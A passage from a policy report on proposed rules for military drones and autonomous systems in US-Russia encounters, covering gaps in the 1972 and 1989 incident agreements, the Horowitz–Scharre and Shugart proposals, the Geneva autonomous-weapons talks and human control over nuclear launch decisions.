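The American response affects how Russia judges that chance. Trump told Fox News that Putin had been landing drones "and a couple of little missiles, by mistake" in Poland. Meduza's *Trump says Putin launched a couple of small missiles into Poland* (2026) linked the remark to the landings of 20 November, but he may have made it a day earlier, about previous incidents. Treating an uncertain case as an accident makes immediate retaliation less likely, which is valuable if it was an accident, but if it was a test, Russia learns to expect few consequences for the next one.

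Both readings are probably partly right, and Russia seems to apply them to different countries. It keeps emergency contacts with Washington and NATO, which could prevent the worst outcome, but refuses Britain the routine contact that would make everyday encounters less frightening. Under the calculation, a state that uses risk as leverage would behave this way. Russia could also be refusing because it is angry at Britain's support for Ukraine, or because it believes that only Washington's decisions matter. Russia would give up little if Gerasimov returned Knighton's calls, and doing so could weaken the case for the leverage explanation.

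## Rules proposed for uncrewed and autonomous systems

The United States and the Soviet Union wrote their main rules for military encounters in 1972 and 1989, when nearly every warship and combat aircraft had people aboard. Those rules give drones little protection. Analysts linked to the Center for a New American Security have published two sets of proposals to address this. The first, from 2021, is by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. The second, from 2024, is by Thomas Shugart, the retired submarine commander who drafted the rules tested in the South China Sea exercise.

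### What the existing agreements cover

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 defines aircraft as "military manned" craft, which excludes drones such as the Reaper. It defines a ship as a warship, with a commissioned commander and a crew under naval discipline, or a naval auxiliary. The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (2022) also requires a warship to have a crew, but it requires an auxiliary vessel only to be owned or controlled by the military and used non-commercially. A government could therefore argue that its drone boat counts as an auxiliary.

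*Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) claims that the Russian pilots who dumped fuel on an American drone and flew in front of it in March 2023 would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The agreement mostly supports this claim. It requires pilots to use the greatest caution and prudence in approaching the other side's aircraft, and 19 passes ending in a collision plainly do not meet that standard. The agreement's specific bans fit the incident less well, because the ban on dropping objects concerns hazards to ships and the ban on simulated attacks covers only the simulated use of weapons. Russia could therefore argue that no listed ban covers dumping fuel on an aircraft, which would leave the United States to rely on the general duty of caution.

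Russia could not have avoided the agreement by claiming the waters around Crimea. A U.S. Navy document (2021) cites the agreement under an amended title that refers to waters outside the territorial sea. American officials placed the encounter about 45 miles from Crimea, which is well outside the 12-nautical-mile territorial sea regardless of who owns the peninsula.

The *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1989) has a different gap. It defines an aircraft as any military aircraft other than a spacecraft, so it covers a Reaper. However, its ban on hampering the other side's forces applies only in a "Special Caution Area" that both governments have designated, and they are not publicly known to have designated one over the Black Sea. Neither agreement therefore protected the drone from that kind of flying in March 2023, because the 1972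 agreement's restrictions on such flying did not cover the drone.

Another part of the 1989 agreement, which applies everywhere in peacetime, bans interfering with command networks in ways that could damage the other side's equipment. Jamming a drone's control link could cause such damage. Personnel who are close to the other side's forces and detect interference may report it, and the side causing it must then stop. This procedure is harder to apply to drones because the crew of a Reaper, for example, may be thousands of kilometres away.

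The rules on accidental border crossings have a similar weakness. Personnel who realise that they may enter the other side's territory must keep trying to make radio contact and take account of any instructions, but a drone that has lost its link cannot receive instructions. Its operators could still warn the other side through military channels, which the agreement also allows.

Communication under the 1972 agreement also depends on people. The European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016) lists the duty to signal "operations and intentions" with the lights, flags and codes that sailors already use. A drone boat's camera may record such a signal, but its software may not be able to interpret it.

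Shugart finds similar gaps in two wider sets of rules. The international collision regulations need new provisions on lights, sound and distress signals, and remote operators' responsibilities. Navies of the western Pacific, including those of the United States and Russia, adopted the voluntary Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea in 2014. The code does not count uncrewed vessels as warships and provides no way to communicate with them.

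Washington and Moscow may be able to close the gap in the 1972 agreement by amending it, as they have done before, without a new treaty. The Federation of American Scientists describes a 1973 protocol in which each side promised not to simulate attacks on the other's non-military ships. The two governments changed the agreement again in 1998 by exchanging diplomatic notes, and they could remove the word "manned" in the same way. Neither would have to give up a weapon, since the agreement does not limit the size or armament of their forces.

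Even an amended agreement would cover only American and Russian forces, so it would not apply to Ukraine's drones. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral Military Agreements Between NATO Member States and the Soviet Union* lists 12 NATO members that have incident agreements with Moscow. Turkey is one of them, but Romania and Bulgaria are not, so no such agreement governs an encounter between a Romanian F-16 and a Russian drone.

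### An agreement on autonomous incidents

In their paper for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement". They use the 1972 agreement and maritime prize law as models. Prize law, which began in the 12th century, set rules for which vessels warships and privateers could attack, how they had to identify themselves and how they had to treat captured crews. Captains needed these rules because they were out of contact with their governments for long periods, as autonomous boats may be today.

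The proposed agreement would set rules for how autonomous systems operate, especially at sea and in the air. The parties would also share information about deployments in disputed areas and consult each other about incidents, perhaps over a hotline. Horowitz and Scharre think such an agreement could work without being legally binding, as long as each side knows what to expect.

The main advantage of a minimum distance rule is that outsiders can check compliance by observing what a machine does, even though they cannot inspect its code. Radar can show whether a drone boat has come within 500 metres of a crewed ship, but not whether a person reviewed the boat's choice of target. The rule would also limit feedback between opposing machines, because neither could keep responding to the other by moving closer.

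Horowitz and Scharre prefer rules that a state harms itself by breaking. For instance, an army that fakes surrenders teaches its enemy to ignore real ones. They suggest that a country could even act alone by announcing that its autonomous ships will return fire but never shoot first. If every country did the same, the arrangement could be stable. But a ship could falsely detect an attack and open fire, or a government could start a fight and claim that the other side's machine fired first. Software logs might not settle the dispute, because each side would suspect the other of altering them.

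Prize law also shows how rules can fail when obeying them becomes too dangerous. In the First World War, submarines could not feasibly follow the rules for attacking merchant ships without surfacing, which exposed them to attack. The result was unrestricted submarine warfare. Rules for drones could fail for the same reason. Russia and Ukraine would be unlikely to accept a rule requiring the drone boats they use against each other to broadcast their positions, because that would make the boats easier to destroy.

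#### Markings

Horowitz and Scharre also suggest marking each machine with its degree of autonomy, using paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast. They compare this to a fighter pilot tipping a wing to show the missiles underneath. But a label is weaker evidence than visible missiles because it can be false. A military could label a remotely piloted drone autonomous to frighten others away, or change a drone's settings without updating its label.

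Even an honest marking could mislead. Many systems have several modes, which their own operators can misunderstand, as the Patriot shootdown of the American F-18 showed. A foreign pilot would have much less information than those operators. Markings are probably the least useful of these measures, at least until militaries agree on what the categories mean.

#### Areas closed to autonomous systems

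States could also agree to keep autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as demilitarised zones, airliner routes, places with overlapping territorial claims, or other countries' exclusive economic zones. The United States would almost certainly refuse the last option because it would be very unequal in the Black Sea, all of which lies in some country's territorial waters or economic zone. Russia could operate autonomous systems off its own coast, while the United States, which has no coast there, could not operate them anywhere on the sea.

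A smaller closed area near Crimea would raise the question of whose waters it covered. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge that governments may think any such restriction weakens their claims. They think closed areas would work best where both sides already accept that a dispute exists and have measures to keep their forces apart.

#### Testing

To reduce malfunctions, Horowitz and Scharre suggest that countries publish information about how they test military AI and promote common standards. They also warn that better testing will make a rival's weapons more effective. A more reliable Russian drone would be less likely to hit a block of flats in Romania by mistake, but more likely to hit its intended target in Ukraine. Washington might want to share methods for preventing accidental launches, but it would have little reason to help Russian drones navigate through jamming.

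### Shugart's measures

Shugart argues that rivals who distrust each other should begin with behaviour they can verify and build on rules they already follow. Some of his measures would apply existing agreements to uncrewed systems. He would also discourage interference with these systems. The 2014 memorandum between the United States and China, for example, tells commanders not to shine lights at a ship's bridge or lasers at people, but does not address blinding a drone's sensors or jamming its control link.

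His more ambitious measures include a way to announce that a machine has "gone rogue", meaning that its owner no longer controls it. Similar signals already exist. A ship that cannot manoeuvre shows two red lights at night or two black balls by day, and some drones can broadcast a transponder code for a lost link. In June 2026 Ukraine warned Romania that it had lost control of four drone boats before one of them reached Constanța, and the warning made the boat's arrival easier to explain.

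This measure addresses machines that nobody can recall and doubt about whether anyone ordered their actions. It would not help with malfunctions that the software fails to detect, such as mistaking an airliner for a fighter, because the system would not send a signal.

An owner could abuse the signal by attacking on purpose and claiming a malfunction. In the earlier example of a violent year, only 9% of the armed drones that come close to ships or platforms are strays. If owners send the signal for 95% of strays and fake it in 30% of attacks, an officer who receives it should estimate the chance of a genuine stray at about 24%. If owners fake it in only 5% of attacks, the chance rises to about 65%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the signal's value depends heavily on how often owners fake it.

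A rule that anyone may destroy a machine after its owner has declared it out of control could discourage false declarations. A state that had really lost control of a machine would give up little, since it might lose the machine anyway. An attacker who made a false declaration would be allowing the defenders to destroy the machine before it reached its target. The rule could not deter a government that claimed a malfunction only after an attack, so officials should give such late claims much less weight.

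Shugart also proposes zones in which states would operate only unarmed uncrewed systems. He doubts that the United States and China would accept permanent zones, but thinks one or both militaries could announce zones when tensions rise. An unarmed machine cannot open fire because of a faulty classification, though it can still collide with something or cross a border. Such zones would have limited appeal for Russia, which complained in June 2024 that unarmed American drones were helping Ukraine choose targets.

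The table sets out the main difficulties of each measure, including a ban on uncrewed nuclear platforms that both proposals contain.

| Measure | Problem it addresses | Can the other side verify it? | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum distances and rules on manoeuvres | Feedback; programs that no longer suit the situation | Yes, with radar and video | Harassment from just outside the limit |
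| Promise not to shoot first | Feedback; exchanges too fast for review | Only after shooting starts, and perhaps not then | Falsely claiming to have been attacked |
| Markings for autonomy | Doubt about who gave the order | No | False or outdated labels |
| Areas closed to autonomous systems | Unforeseen interactions | It can detect a drone, but not how autonomous it is | Strengthening a territorial claim |
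| Consultation and hotlines | Doubt about who gave the order | It can test the line, but not the honesty of the answers | Lying to delay a response |
| Published testing standards | Malfunction | Hardly at all | Claiming to have done tests that never took place |
| Ban on blinding sensors or jamming links | Malfunction; machines that nobody can recall | Partly, because a victim may not be able to trace the source | Blaming interference for a deliberate act |
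| Out-of-control signal | Machines that nobody can recall; doubt about who gave the order | Partly, from how the machine moves | Disguising an attack |
| Zones for unarmed systems only | Malfunction; exchanges too fast for review | Partly, because weapons may be inside the machine | Hiding weapons or protecting surveillance flights |
| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms | Nuclear-armed machines that nobody can recall | Not without inspections | Calling the platform a missile or torpedo |

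### What carries over to Russia

Shugart wrote about the United States and China, and some of his reasoning does not apply to the Black Sea. He worries that in the Pacific each navy would have a strong incentive to fire first, because the side that attacks effectively first tends to win in missile warfare at sea. The United States has no warships in the Black Sea, so that danger is much smaller there.

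He also says Chinese officials treat communication links as a reward for American good behaviour and deliberately make encounters seem dangerous to discourage American operations. Russia's harassment of drones fits the second pattern, though Moscow has been more willing than Beijing to keep emergency lines to Washington open.

Shugart describes three routes to new rules:

- The United States could declare, alone or with other countries, that it will apply existing rules to uncrewed vessels and aircraft.
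- It could negotiate small additions to existing agreements, and both sides could promise to follow international guidance as far as practicable.
- It could negotiate a fuller agreement containing his more ambitious measures.

A declaration would be the quickest of these proposals to apply with Russia, but would achieve the least by itself. It would govern how American pilots behave near Russian drones, while the recent problem over the Black Sea has been Russian pilots' conduct around American drones. It would still weaken the excuse that the rules do not protect drones. Shugart notes that China might be suspicious of an American initiative, and Russia probably would be too.

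Small additions should be easier to draft for Russia than for China, because the 1972 and 1989 agreements already provide a legal basis. Under the 1989 agreement, either government can propose a Special Caution Area, which the other can accept or decline. In such an area over the Black Sea, the existing ban on dangerous hampering would protect drones without amending the treaty. The agreement also preserves both sides' rights of navigation and overflight, so the two governments would not first have to settle who owns Crimea.

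Russia has benefited from harassing other countries' drones, which is a political obstacle to agreeing on rules. The earlier calculation suggested that a state that uses danger as leverage has the least reason to accept rules on close approaches. Moscow might become more interested if it had more surveillance drones of its own to protect. It would also want to know whether a Special Caution Area would hinder its defences against Ukraine, which would not be bound by the area's rules.

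A fuller agreement seems unlikely while the war in Ukraine continues. Shugart judged that the fighting made arms control for uncrewed systems improbable, and he recommended focusing on confidence-building measures instead. He also cautions that such measures cannot stop deliberate escalation. India and China, for example, had several border agreements before deadly clashes began there in 2020. Horowitz and Scharre see the same case more hopefully. Both armies generally avoided using firearms, as earlier agreements required, which probably reduced the number of deaths.

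### The Political Declaration and the talks in Geneva

The broadest existing statement on military AI is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but Russia had not. It calls on militaries to test their systems, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These are sensible precautions against malfunctions, but the declaration is not legally binding, has no inspections, and sets no rules for encounters between opposing systems.

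Governments have discussed legal limits on autonomous weapons at the UN for 13 years. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so a few states can block a proposal. Russia has long argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. LB.ua reported that more than 100 states at the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026 wanted a new treaty, and that Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept one.

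A dispute over the rights of observers disrupted the first day of the conference, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that by the morning of 21 November, after talks through the night, Russia still refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The participants agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding what it would contain or whether it would be binding.

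The United States also opposed binding rules, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference president, Julien Thoni, said the next two years of work would clarify which weapons humanitarian law prohibits and which states could regulate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant step but admitted it fell short of the secretary-general's hopes. The coalition Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

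The decision is a serious disappointment for people who want a treaty, but it matters less for accidental escalation between the United States and Russia. The Geneva talks mainly concern whether and how autonomous weapons may lawfully attack people and objects, so even a strong treaty might not cover unarmed surveillance drones, remotely piloted aircraft or a Russian pilot's behaviour near them. A treaty could still help by requiring weapons that people can supervise and deactivate, which would reduce the danger from armed boats like the one in the invented Black Sea encounter.

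The American and Russian positions in Geneva do not rule out an agreement on conduct. Both governments oppose legal limits on the weapons themselves, but rules about how close a drone may fly to a ship would still let them build and use almost any drone they want.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in November 2024. Russia joined neither statement.

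In November 2026 an agreement that included Russia briefly seemed possible. The South China Morning Post reported on 11 November that American, Russian and Chinese officials were discussing limits on AI in nuclear arsenals before their leaders met in Shenzhen. According to the newspaper's account, as relayed in The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026), the war in Ukraine and North Korea's nuclear weapons had largely dropped off the agenda, and negotiators had then concentrated on areas of possible consensus. RBC-Ukraine reported that one unnamed source thought AI was a relatively easy subject because none of the three countries would have to change its policy much.

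Arms control was harder because the United States wanted tighter control over all three arsenals, while China preferred to discuss nuclear transparency. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that Russia was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament but that China opposed putting it on the agenda, according to Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026).

The leaders met for 90 minutes on 19 November, and their declaration did not mention AI. Its four points, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), cover UN reform, oil products, international courts and nuclear war. The promised dialogue on nuclear risks could still take up AI. The leaders' reasons for leaving it out are not publicly known. William Yang, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, said in Cole's *Winners and Losers From Trump, Xi and Putin’s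 Summit* (2026) that China had avoided committing to three-way nuclear negotiations. That explains the absence of arms control better than the absence of an AI pledge that China had already made with the United States.

A Russian pledge would be welcome but might change little. Horowitz and Scharre observe that states would probably sign only if the pledge matched what they already do. Russia might even be able to keep Perimeter by describing the role of its local commanders as human control, and other governments could not check the software.

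A strict ban on automatic retaliation could do harm by removing a system that reassures leaders when they receive an uncertain warning. This is a reason to combine any ban with better communications and warning systems, so that leaders have less to fear from waiting.

A pledge about launch decisions also does not cover the information that leads to them. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, people would have decided whether to launch, but computers gave them false reports. If AI produces a convincing but mistaken warning, a president who approves a launch because of it is still formally in control. A more useful agreement would require officers to check a warning against separate sensors before treating it as an attack, though that too would be hard to verify.

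The proposed ban on uncrewed nuclear platforms is defined in a way that might exempt Russia's Poseidon. Horowitz and Scharre would ban only platforms designed to return, such as the uncrewed bomber that Russian military officials have raised as an idea, and would exempt one-way vehicles such as missiles. They mention Poseidon, under its earlier name Status-6, as a system that might make a state reluctant to accept the ban. But Poseidon travels one way to its target, so Russia could call it a torpedo and keep it.

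Shugart's proposal to ban uncrewed platforms from carrying nuclear weapons could lead to the same dispute. Horowitz and Scharre argued in 2021 that states would find it easier to ban nuclear-armed uncrewed platforms before anyone had deployed one. Russia has since moved closer to deploying Poseidon.
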